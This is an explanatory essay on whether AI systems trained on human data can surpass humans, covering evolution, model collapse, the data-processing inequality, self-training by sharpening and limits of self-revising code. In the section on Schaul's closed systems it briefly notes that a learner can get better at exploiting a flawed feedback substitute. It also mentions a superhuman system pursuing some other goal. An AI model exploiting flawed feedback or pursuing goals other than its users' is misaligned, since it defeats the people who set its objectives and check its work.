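A machine that learned its skills from people could use them better than people do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov. Its programmers built it to do some of what they tried to do at the board, such as considering different ways the game could go, but much faster and more accurately. They think an AI could do the same with general reasoning, learning patterns of thought from people and applying them faster and with fewer mistakes.

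Making fewer mistakes can amount to a new ability. If an argument has 100 steps and one error ruins the result, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it correctly about 37% of the time. If their error rate falls to one in 1,000 steps, they will succeed about 90% of the time. They can now rely on arguments that used to fail more often than not, without having learned anything new.

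The chess example is still a favourable one. Deep Blue's programmers could give it the exact consequences of every legal move, and nobody can do that for a business plan or a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares also conceded in early 2025 that language models were not quite able to surpass the people they learned from. In a later note they add that AI systems have begun to do new mathematics and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways, though their skills did not yet seem general enough to beat the best people at the most visionary research. (They argue separately that predicting human text can itself demand more than human ability.)

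### What evolution got from outside

Evolution produced human intelligence without a superior mind to copy, which is good evidence that a leap in intelligence doesn't need one. But it isn't evidence that such a leap can happen in a closed system, because evolution always had outside input. Cold, hunger and predators tested every animal, and the sun supplied the energy.

The distinction between natural and artificial selection matters when people propose to evolve intelligence on a computer. Chalmers suggested in a talk, as The New Atlantis reported, that simulated evolution was the most plausible way to get intelligence that amplifies itself, and that the original intelligence need not be very smart. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that this mixes up natural selection with artificial selection, and physical evolution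 with virtual evolution. He has a point, because somebody has to write the simulated environment and decide what counts as success, which nature did not need people to do. However, people may have to do this only once, and they need not be able to pass the tests they write.

A second difficulty is time. Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) roughly estimates the computing power needed to repeat evolution by brute force. It assumes that about 10^25 neurons exist in all the animals alive at one time. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation was. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Computers have become much faster since, but they are still far short of that range.

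Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution's search, though. Evolution was not aiming at intelligence, and much of the selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by many factors of ten, but they cannot say whether it would be five or 25. Evolution also already had a realistic world to work in, and simulating one in full physical detail would be hopeless. They doubt that full detail is necessary, since an artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of the savannah. Blind search alone looks too slow, and the most promising searches use what people have already learned, or what the system learns as it goes.

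Intelligence might also have evolved on Earth by luck. However unlikely it is to evolve on a given planet, everyone who asks about the odds lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock would normally take a million years to open, those who succeed will report opening it in something like 15 minutes. We can therefore infer very little about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from the fact that it evolved here.

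The best reply is that intelligence also evolved separately in other animals. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants became intelligent independently too. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Intelligence at that level is apparently not very unlikely once nervous systems exist. But nervous systems evolved only once, as Shulman and Bostrom admit, and no other species has reached the human level. Their analysis of how long each stage took suggests that at most one very improbable step has happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago. Earlier stages could still have involved extraordinary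 luck.

Even if people are not near the limit, the possible gains beyond human ability might be small. Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel have argued from the trade-offs in biological intelligence that any mind must give up one ability to gain another. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that the trade-offs that constrain human thinking do not limit artificial minds. Some trade-offs must apply to machines too, since no memory is infinite, but a machine that can use a thousand times as much power as a brain may not face the same ones.

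Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously. If a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible a further gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, no later system will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. He doubts this would happen, because small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Turing could help to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. That comparison is hard to turn into a rate of return, since Turing also had his education and his colleagues. Chalmers adds that a modest gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. Waiting for experiments would still limit progress in fields such as medicine.

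## The case that people are the source AI needs

Evolution got its outside input from cold, hunger and predators. Language models get most of theirs from people, who wrote the text they learn from and judged many of the models' answers. Some researchers conclude that these models are a new way for people to use one another's knowledge, and that it is a mistake to think of them as minds.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. This definition includes printing but not the steam engine, even though the steam engine changed culture a great deal.

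A market price is an example of a social technology. When flour becomes more expensive, a baker can use less of it without knowing which harvest failed, because the price summarises what thousands of other people know. On this view, a language model summarises human writing in a similar way and loses some detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is relying on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote and on the judgments of the people who rated the model's answers.

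The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) gives a reason to expect AI models to have trouble with new ideas. Developers train a model to do well on average, so they accept worse performance in rare situations in return for better performance in common ones. The model may therefore do badly on something novel without giving any sign of it.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that culture advances through a balance of imitation, which passes on what people already know, and innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. If everyone in a fishing village copied the best net and nobody altered it, the nets would stop improving. If language models can only imitate, a society of them would stall in the same way without people to innovate.

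A model can be a cultural technology and still surpass the people it learned from. A market price reflects more than any one trader knows, and Farrell and colleagues think large models may similarly find patterns in human culture that no person has noticed. They also see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't find out the truth about the world as people do, although in 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from doing so. Calling models cultural technologies fits pretraining better than the reinforcement learning that now follows it, because a model that learns from whether its program passes a test is learning something that no human author wrote down.

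AI could depend on people in three ways that are easy to confuse. It may have needed them in the past to write its training text and the first programs. It may need them continually for new ideas. It may also need them to say what they want, since only they know that.

### Finding a new use for a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested whether models could innovate by asking them to replace a missing tool. Suppose someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot will work, because its base can be traced. In a separate imitation task, the researchers asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

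Thirty adults and 42 children aged three to seven took part. The children saw animations, while the models received text and answered each question six times, once for each possible order of the options. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| | Familiar pairing (imitation) | New use (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
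| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The adults did better at finding new uses than at familiar pairings, but every model did worse. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 scored 8.9%, far below chance, which suggests that the ruler was misleading it. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation. An earlier version of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), reported the same contrast before they added GPT-4, which came much closer to the children than the other models did.

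They also describe a machine that lights up when certain blocks, or certain combinations of blocks, are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks, but language models given a written account of the children's trials did not. This comparison is harder to interpret because the models could not try any blocks. Some models also cited the researchers' earlier papers about the machine as the source of their answers.

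Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, question the conclusion about tools. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and Yiu and colleagues did not infer that children struggle to innovate. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, so that no model could have learned the answers in training, and added a tempting wrong answer to each. In one problem, the right answer was to dig a hole with a table tennis racket.

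Later models and 100 adults in the UK attempted the problems. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, it scored 12 to 14 points below the adults. When prompted to evaluate each object separately first, it scored 85%, less than one point below them. In a second experiment, five extra objects made the problems harder for both people and models, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored well above chance.

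This study used new problems and tested no children, so it was not an exact repeat of the first. But a model little more than a year newer than GPT-4 matched the adults on harder problems of the same type. The 2023 scores are therefore poor evidence that learning from text rules out this sort of innovation.

Both studies also made the task easier by including the right object on the list. Thinking of the teapot without being shown one would be more impressive. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) gave more recent models a game in which they had to discover the tool themselves. The player has to open about ten locked doors. Examining a door drops a shard and the key to a random door, possibly a key the player already has. Two particular kinds of shard combine to make a machine that produces the key to any door. All the objects are named with random letters, so nothing the model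 has read about keys or machines can help.

The player can also ignore the machine and keep examining doors. With ten doors, collecting every key by chance takes about 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 examinations on average, and opening the doors takes ten more actions, for a total of about 39. The game allows 47 actions, 20% more than that, so brute force is possible but risky.

Larger models generally won more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a similar reversal occurred among the Qwen models. The larger models usually collected the right shards and used the machine well if they built it, but they were less likely to put the shards together. This may sometimes have been sensible, because brute force can be the better choice when there are few doors or many kinds of shard. No people played the game, so we don't know whether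 people would have built the machine more often. The models sometimes invented an unfamiliar tool without instructions, which pure imitation would not explain, but greater capability did not make them more likely to do it.

### Past help and continuing help

AI clearly needed people in the past. Human cultural evolution generated the data on which the most intelligent algorithms trained, as Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. But Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, a mathematical study of systems that revise themselves, cautions that even if people wrote a program, this does not show that a person is needed every time it is later used or improved. Human writing might be needed only to get AI started, just as a cook who learned everything from her grandmother can go on inventing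 dishes after her grandmother's death.

Whether AI continues to need people for new ideas depends partly on where else new information can come from. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues imagine an algorithm that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, in which light or electrons pass through two narrow openings and form stripes, as waves would. They say it could not have predicted the result. This slightly understates what theorists can do, since the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed in 1924 that electrons behave like waves, before anyone had observed it. However, he was building on earlier experiments with light, which suggests that even thinkers who get ahead of the evidence need some evidence to start from.

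In this example, the algorithm lacks an experimental result, and the stripes would also appear if a robot ran the experiment. People would be essential only if nothing else could think of the experiment or carry it out.

Programs can already generate data by acting, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues warn that the supply of new data often runs out. In a small, unchanging world, a program settles into repeating the same actions and sees nothing new. A model that trains naively on its own output tends to lose the rare cases. They propose having many AI systems interact, so that each one's behaviour changes the situation the others face, much as faster cheetahs put pressure on their prey to become faster. They conceded in 2024 that existing systems of this kind still failed to keep building innovations on earlier ones, as human culture does. Such interaction might replace people as a source of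 novelty, but it had not yet worked well enough to show that people are dispensable.

People also supply judgements. Farrell and colleagues mention tens of thousands of workers who rate the outputs of models, as well as users who need skill and background knowledge to get useful answers. Automatic checks can replace the raters in some subjects. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and find that training on a model's own outputs works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, but less well elsewhere. Success in comforting someone whose father has just died, for example, depends on how that person feels, and a machine would have to learn about such feelings from people before it could judge them.

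### Knowing what someone wants

Suppose a widow has to leave her house either to her niece or to a donkey sanctuary. She decides without telling anyone or writing it down, and nothing she has said or done suggests which she chose. An AI system has to fill in the name on her will.

Lu proves that no system can guarantee the right answer in a case like this. The system observes the same things whether she chose her niece or the donkeys, so a fixed rule gives the same answer either way and must be wrong in one of the two cases. More computation doesn't help, because anything the system works out from identical observations will also be identical. In general, a rule that is always right exists exactly when situations that look the same to the system also require the same answer.

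The proof rules out a guarantee of being right, but a system can still guess well. If nine out of ten people in the widow's position choose the niece, a system that always writes down the niece will be right nine times out of ten.

One truthful message removes the problem. Once the widow says "the donkeys", the system can store her answer and fill in the will without consulting her again. The proof also stops applying if something else reveals her choice, such as a letter to her sister. Lu emphasises that the proof assumes only the person knows the goal in a particular situation, and that the mathematics does not show people always have such exclusive knowledge.

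Most human wishes are much less secret than the widow's. A person or a model that reads widely will learn that people want to be healthy and don't like being cheated. But people change their minds, and they often don't know what they want until they have seen the options, so one message would rarely be enough in practice, even though it is enough in the proof.

This kind of dependence affects whether a system does what people want, but it doesn't limit how capable the system can become. The system that cannot tell whether the widow prefers her niece or the donkeys might still draft wills better than any lawyer. People who want superhuman AI to serve them need to tell it what they want, or leave enough evidence for it to find out. But a system that pursues some other goal could become superhuman without that information.

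### Deciding which questions matter

Research may be an exception, because doing it well includes choosing a good goal. Researchers call skill at choosing which problems and ideas to pursue "research taste." There are infinitely many true statements, and almost all of them interest nobody. A proof checker would accept a correct proof that 4,817 × 6,203 = 29,879,851 or a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't identify which result matters to mathematicians.

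Whether a question is interesting may depend on human purposes. The cause of malaria matters more than the number of pebbles on a beach because people die of malaria. A system without access to human purposes could keep producing correct results that nobody has any reason to want. Chen, Wang and Qu make the related point that better checkers can help tell whether an attempt succeeded, but somebody or something still has to choose what is worth checking. They also cite Anthropic's view that choosing research directions is what still holds its systems back in AI research.

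One reply is that a model may be able to learn taste from which past work led to progress. Developers could give it everything scientists published up to 2010, ask which of the latest ideas other researchers would build on, and score its predictions against what had happened by 2020, without asking anyone for a new judgement. Human researchers also seem to learn taste partly by seeing which of their own and their colleagues' projects succeeded.

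However, the record contains little about good ideas that nobody pursued, and researchers may build on an idea because it is fashionable or easy to fund. The record also reflects human purposes, so a model that learned from it would get its taste from people, even if it never needed their input again.

How much this matters depends on the goal of the research. If the goal is to train a model faster, timing the training shows whether an experiment worked. Taste is then mostly guessing which experiments will succeed, and past results are good evidence about that. But we cannot use past results to decide whether it would be better to make AI more persuasive or more honest, because people who disagree about that also disagree about what would count as progress.

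## What information theory allows a closed system to gain

In Lu's example of the widow's will, the AI system could not work out whether she had chosen her niece or the donkeys, however much it computed, because it observed the same things either way. The data-processing inequality is a more general theorem of this kind from information theory, the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another. It gives the argument for an outside source its most exact form, but it lets a closed system gain more than it first appears to allow.

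### The data-processing inequality

Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin where nobody else can see it. She signals the result to Ben, who reads the signal correctly 90% of the time. Ben tells Cara over a bad phone line, and she hears him correctly 90% of the time. Information theory measures how much each of them knows in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Ben has about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. Cara has about 0.32 bits, because she is right only 82% of the time, including the 1% when both she and Ben make a mistake and the two cancel out.

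Cara may be much cleverer than Ben, but if he is her only source, she can't know more about the coin than he does. The data-processing inequality says that this is always so. If *Y* depends on *M* only through *X*, then

*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *X*),

where *I*(*M*; *X*) is the number of bits that *X* reveals about *M*. The proof is short. What *X* and *Y* together reveal about *M* is the same whichever we look at first. If we look at *X* first, *Y* adds nothing, because it depends on *M* only through *X*. If we look at *Y* first, *X* may still add something, and it can't add less than nothing. So *I*(*M*; *X*) equals *I*(*M*; *Y*) plus an amount that is zero or more.

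For a language model, *M* could be the state of the world, *X* the text it learned from, and *Y* anything that the model or its successors produce after being sealed off. A sealed model whose text stops in 1900 could only guess the winner of the 1950 football World Cup. Random guessing doesn't get around the theorem, because a random number with no connection to the world carries no information about it. The same is true in evolution, where copying errors in genes carry no information about the climate. That information enters when badly adapted animals die.

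The theorem limits only what a system can learn about things its starting information leaves open. For the woman alone with her chess set, those include other players' habits but not which positions win and which lose, because the rulebook settles that. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent her from learning everything about those positions. In the theorem's terms, she has full information about chess before she moves a piece, because it doesn't account for the work of drawing consequences, which Turing thought people undervalued.

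### Having information and finding it

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, makes the difference exact with an example about searching, which the computer scientist and two co-authors added when they revised the paper. Suppose that someone has hidden an item in one of 1,024 positions in a list, each equally likely. Finding it takes 10 bits of information, because 2^10 = 1,024. The complete list contains all 10 bits, since anyone who reads it from end to end will know where the item is. A learner who can inspect only *b* positions gains on average

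10 − (1 − *b*/1,024) × log₂(1,024 − *b*) bits.

If she inspects 512 positions, she has an even chance of finding the item. If she doesn't find it, 512 positions remain, and identifying the right one would take 9 more bits. On average she still lacks 4.5 bits, so she has gained 5.5. Inspecting 256 positions gives her about 2.8 bits, and inspecting 768 gives her 8. The list has not changed, and she never has more than the 10 bits it contained.

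More computation can therefore make a learner better informed in practice without any new data. A better method can do the same with less computation. If the list were in alphabetical order, a learner who noticed this could find an entry by looking in the middle, discarding the wrong half and repeating, which takes about ten looks.

Zenil and his co-authors also tested the idea on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of zeros and ones. Each program received the first 16 digits and predicted the next 64. The researchers let some of the programs consider longer and longer rules without giving them more digits. The most accurate program averaged the predictions of every rule that fitted the 16 digits, and got 74.8% of the new digits right. A small neural network trained to predict the next digit got 54.4%, little better than tossing a coin.

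This comparison favours the programs that searched, because they started with a list of possible rules that included the correct one, while the network had no list. It still shows that searching longer can improve predictions from the same evidence. The paper doesn't conclude that a neural network could never learn to search this way.

### Training a model to copy itself

The inequality limits how much a closed system can gain, but some training methods produce no gain. The simplest is to have a model write text and then train its successor to predict that text.

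Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Sydney the other 40%, and a successor is trained on its answers. Training minimizes the successor's average surprisal, a score in bits that is higher when the successor gives those answers lower probability. If the successor also says Canberra 60% of the time, its score is 0.97. If it says Canberra 90% of the time, which would be an improvement, its score rises to 1.42, because it now gives Sydney a probability of only 10% while the predecessor names Sydney 40% of the time. Training would push it back towards 60%.

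This holds for any set of answers. If *P* stands for the predecessor's probabilities and *Q* for the successor's, the average score is

*H*(*P*) + *D*(*P*‖*Q*),

where *H*(*P*) is a fixed amount that depends only on the predecessor. *D*(*P*‖*Q*), a measure of how far *Q* is from *P*, is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So the best possible successor is an exact copy. Nothing in the score favours true answers over false ones.

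A real successor learns from a limited number of examples, which makes matters worse. We can measure a model's diversity by the chance that two of its answers differ, which is 48% for the model that is unsure about Canberra. Suppose the successor learns from *N* answers and reproduces their proportions exactly. Two of its answers are then two random draws from those *N* examples. With probability 1/*N*, both draws pick the same example, so they agree. Otherwise they pick two separate answers from the predecessor, which differ as often as any two of the predecessor's answers. So each round multiplies the diversity, on average, by 1 − 1/*N*. If *N* is 100, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 rounds, because 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

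If the rounds continue with the same *N*, the successors eventually all give the same answer. Sampling leaves each answer's expected share unchanged, so Canberra, which started at 60%, has a 60% chance of becoming that answer, and Sydney has a 40% chance. This is a simple mathematical form of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose diversity or accuracy.

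### How much outside data is enough

In the first version of a paper, from January 2026, Zenil claimed to prove that collapse was inevitable if the share of outside data in each round of training fell towards zero. Outside data help correct a model's errors, so Zenil reasoned that with less outside data, random errors would accumulate and the model would drift from the truth. The paper concluded that intelligence cannot grow in a closed loop and that AI would always need outside data. It made an exception for formal settings, such as games, where a program can check the result perfectly.

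The authors later called some of these formulations too strong. The revised paper explains that the share of outside data can fall towards zero without ruining the model, because small corrections can add up. If *α* is the share of outside data in a round, and the successor learns the mixture perfectly, the round multiplies the model's error by 1 − *α*. Suppose reliable outside text always names Canberra and the model does so 60% of the time, an error of 40 points. If half of the next round's text comes from outside, the error falls to 20 points. If the outside share is a third in the following round and a quarter in the one after that, the error falls to about 13 points and then to 10.

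These shares follow the formula 1/(*t* + 2), where *t* counts the rounds from zero. After *T* rounds, the fraction of the original error that remains is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *T*/(*T* + 1) = 1/(*T* + 1),

which shrinks to nothing as the rounds continue. If the shares are instead 1/(*t* + 2)², so 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, the error never falls below half of its original size.

| Rounds of training | Error left with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Error left with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … |
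|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

Both sets of shares fall toward zero, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never reaches 0.65. In the second case, the model would end up saying Canberra 80% of the time, however long training went on.

The calculation assumes that the successor learns from unlimited examples. With limited ones, each round also adds random error, so the number of examples per round has to grow quickly enough to make this error negligible. The revised paper gives a schedule that works, with (*t* + 2)² examples in each round. The 99th round then has 10,000 examples, of which 1% are from outside.

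But 1% of 10,000 is 100 outside examples, up from two in the first round. The share of outside data falls in every round while the amount rises. So the schedule is a counterexample to the claim that a falling share always causes collapse, but it doesn't describe a system that is learning to do without outside data.

The first version also claimed that one kind of method could escape the data-processing inequality. Such a method looks for a short program that would generate the data, assuming that short programs are more likely to be right. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and thinks of "even numbers" will predict 10 and 12, which were not in the data. The paper now says that these methods obey the inequality too. Infinitely many other rules fit 2, 4, 6, 8 and continue differently. The learner prefers the short one because of an assumption it had from the start, which is very useful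 if the world is simple but may be false.

### A closed loop and a corrected one

A further experiment in the revised paper compared a system learning from itself with systems that receive outside information. It reused the 48 hidden rules, which the researchers had chosen from a set of 11,250. Each system started with the first eight digits that a hidden rule produced and went through 14 rounds of learning.

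In the closed version, the system used the rule it currently favoured to generate another digit and added that digit to its evidence. In another version, the researchers told it the true digit at a random position in each round. In a third, the system asked for the true digit at the position where the leading candidate rules disagreed most. The researchers then tested how well each system predicted 64 further digits.

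| | Accuracy on new digits | Exact rule found |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from its own digits | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Received true digits at random positions | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Chose which true digits to ask for | 100% | 100% |

The closed system's accuracy hardly changed over the 14 rounds. Its favoured rule fitted its evidence perfectly throughout, but so did the other systems' favoured rules, so a good fit was no sign of progress.

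The closed system had little chance of doing better. Eight binary digits can form only 256 different strings, so on average more than 40 of the 11,250 rules share each one. By the data-processing inequality, the system could not learn which of those rules was right from digits it generated itself. The paper describes the other systems as having an independent verifier, but they received a true fact in each round, which is more than a verdict on their own guesses. The experiment doesn't test how far a system could get with verdicts alone.

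The learner can also reduce the number of facts it needs, though not to zero, by choosing its questions well. The system that chose its own questions needed about five rounds on average to find the rule, while the one that received random digits needed about seven.

### What goes in at set-up

In Schaul's example, a sealed mathematics program that might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis has no such shortage of information. If the hypothesis follows from the axioms, then the axioms and the rules of proof already contain all the information needed to prove it. A program with no intelligence could find the proof by listing every possible string of symbols and running a proof checker on each. That would be hopeless in practice, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 symbols. Schaul's program would gain a way to avoid nearly all of this search, by learning to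 break a theorem into smaller results, store them, and use them again.

In Schaul's setup, the builders award points only for proofs of theorems and conjectures that they put in, so the learner earns no points for proving trivial sums it has made up. The outside contribution can be small compared with what follows from it. For example, the standard axioms of set theory fit on one page, and mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics from them.

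Zenil and his co-authors would not call this system closed, because they argue that a model with a sound proof checker, or one that plays a game with fixed rules, has a test that doesn't depend on its own judgment. They agree with Schaul about what the system can do and disagree only about where its boundary lies.

Schaul gives three conditions for improvement in a closed system, and feedback is the hardest to meet outside mathematics. The observer who judges the learner's performance is outside the system and cannot intervene, so the builders have to put in a substitute for the observer's judgment. Reinforcement learning can correct the learner's behaviour when the feedback is good, but not the feedback itself. If the substitute has a flaw, the learner may get better at exploiting it, and nothing within the system will show that this is a mistake.

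Broad enough experience is a separate condition, because even perfect feedback helps only with things the learner tries. A cook with excellent taste who only boils her vegetables will never discover that she prefers them roasted. A closed system therefore has to keep producing varied attempts, and the loss of diversity in repeated self-training shows how easily it could stop doing so. Schaul is least worried about the remaining condition, enough computing power and memory, because he thinks a shortage may be temporary if computers keep improving.

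He asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers, beginning with Socrates and his disciples, who talk for thousands of years without leaving to observe anything. He thinks such a group might produce a great deal. They could correct some false beliefs about the world. Galileo argued that heavy stones can't fall faster than light ones. If they did, tying a light stone to a heavy one would both slow the heavy stone down, as a drag, and speed it up, as extra weight. Even if the argument isn't airtight, the philosophers could have thought of it without dropping a stone. But they could not have worked out that a stone near the Earth's surface gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, because logic alone doesn't determine that number.

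The philosophers could also convince one another of something false, since their only feedback is each other's approval. Schaul proposes replacing the single long conversation with many "language games", each with rules and a way of scoring the players, as a debate or a negotiation might have. A reliable score is easier to write for a narrow game than for wisdom in general, and no single game has to be perfect. Something still has to decide which games are worth playing. Schaul suggests deciding after the players have tried a game for a while, because bad effects are easier to notice than to predict. In a closed system, however, the standard for recognising bad effects must also be there from the start. He adds that, in practice, people building superhuman AI would almost certainly want to keep checking it from outside.

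### Choosing among its own answers

Language models have improved by training on their own answers, even without a checker, which is puzzling if self-training can only produce a copy. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation called sharpening. Models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, so a model can write several answers, pick the one it judges best, and train on its picks to give such answers on the first try. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the model gains no information and only learns to use what it has with less computation.

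In the paper's simplest case, the model's preferred answer is the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The model may seldom give that answer, because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts 60% of its answers with word A and 40% with word B. After A, four endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a 15% chance. After B, one ending has a 90% chance, so that complete answer has a 36% chance. A model that always takes the most likely next word will start with A and miss the most probable answer. Finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard, but comparing the probabilities of two answers is easy.

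Sharpening can improve accuracy a good deal. Imagine a test with two options for each question, and a model that always gives its favourite 60% of the time and the alternative 40%. If its favourite is right on 80% of the questions, its accuracy is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%.

After sharpening, the model always gives its favourite answer, and its accuracy rises to 80%. Sharpening can't raise it further, because it only makes the model favour that answer more strongly. On the other 20% of questions, where that answer is wrong, accuracy falls from 40% to zero. For example, a model that mildly preferred Sydney as the capital of Australia would now say Sydney every time.

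Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six sets of tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat picking the most likely word at each step. Training on the chosen answers also helped in the cases they tested.

They also prove a limit, which depends on how often the model already gives its best answer. If it does so one time in 100, it needs about 100 attempts to have a reasonable chance of giving that answer once. If it does so one time in a million, it needs about a million. In the worst case, no method that only samples answers and compares their probabilities can do better. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers sometimes can, when the problem has enough structure for one answer to give clues about others.

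All this depends on the model being a good judge of its own work. A second model may not help much if it has similar faults. Zenil and his co-authors studied how 26 language models predicted simple sequences of digits, and measured how each model departed from every possible blend of 177,591 simple rules. These departures were more alike between models of the same family, with a typical correlation of 0.47, than between models of different families, where it was 0.29. They call this result exploratory because they chose the test after seeing an earlier one, but it suggests that closely related models are poor sources of outside correction for each other.

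### A predicted plateau

If a model improves because it judges better than it answers, progress should slow as its answers catch up with its judgments. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this into equations. They call the model a solver when it simply answers, and a verifier when it writes several answers and selects one. They measure each by its uncertainty, meaning how improbable the model considers its own answer, so a lower number means a more capable model. If *U*ₛ is the solver's uncertainty, *U*ᵥ the verifier's, and *E* a driving force that depends on the gap between them, then

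d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −*αE* and d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −*βE*.

The solver improves faster than the verifier (*α* > *β*), so the gap between them shrinks and the force weakens. Each round of training removes the same proportion of the gap still left to close. Suppose the solver starts at 10 and the verifier at 6, where lower is better, the solver improves twice as fast, and the force disappears when the gap reaches 1. The solver then falls by 6 and the verifier by 3, so they stop at 4 and 3. If the verifier had started at 5, the solver would have ended at 2. A verifier that starts out better lets the solver perform better in the end, but the solver still plateaus.

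Sun and colleagues borrowed the form of these equations from the physics of potential energy rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. The equations closely fitted the uncertainty of a small model, Phi-4-mini, over ten rounds of training on mathematics problems. That is enough to show progress slowing, but not to show that it would never resume.

The researchers also recorded the percentage of problems that two small models solved in GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. In the last row, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied a limited number of answers for the small models to learn from.

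| | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3% | 73.4% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
| After training on its own answers | 45.1% | 88.5% | 49.2% | 88.7% |
| After training with some outside answers | 46.2% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 87.9% |

The models gained between 13 and 26 points from their own answers, but on problems they had practised on, so the gains on unfamiliar problems might be smaller. The outside answers added at most about three points, and in one case the result was slightly worse. DeepSeek-V3 solved 60.5% of the MATH problems and 91.2% of the GSM8K ones, so its answers could add more on MATH, where they helped most. Adding the outside answers in the first round, in the eighth, or a few at a time made little difference.

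A plateau in uncertainty may not be a plateau in ability, since a model that becomes confident in a wrong answer looks more capable by this measure. But the equations describe only one method of training, and they leave out other ways the model might become a better judge, such as running its programs to see whether they work. They predict where one training loop will stop, and a different loop might improve the model further.

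### Programs that revise their own code

A system might also improve by rewriting its own code, but the theory of computation limits what this can achieve. Lu's study of self-revising systems proves that no revision of its own code lets a system decide its own halting problem. The halting problem is to determine, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. A program that could do this would settle many open questions in mathematics. For example, it is easy to write a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is equivalent to the claim that this program never stops.

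Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, we could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will stop, and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Rewriting its own code doesn't help a closed system, because its first version determines every later one. We can treat the whole sequence as a single program that rewrites itself any number of times and then answers, and write a contrary program to defeat that one too. An outside source that could answer questions no program can answer might let the system solve the ordinary halting problem. But there would then be contrary programs that consult the same source, and the system could not decide whether those halt.

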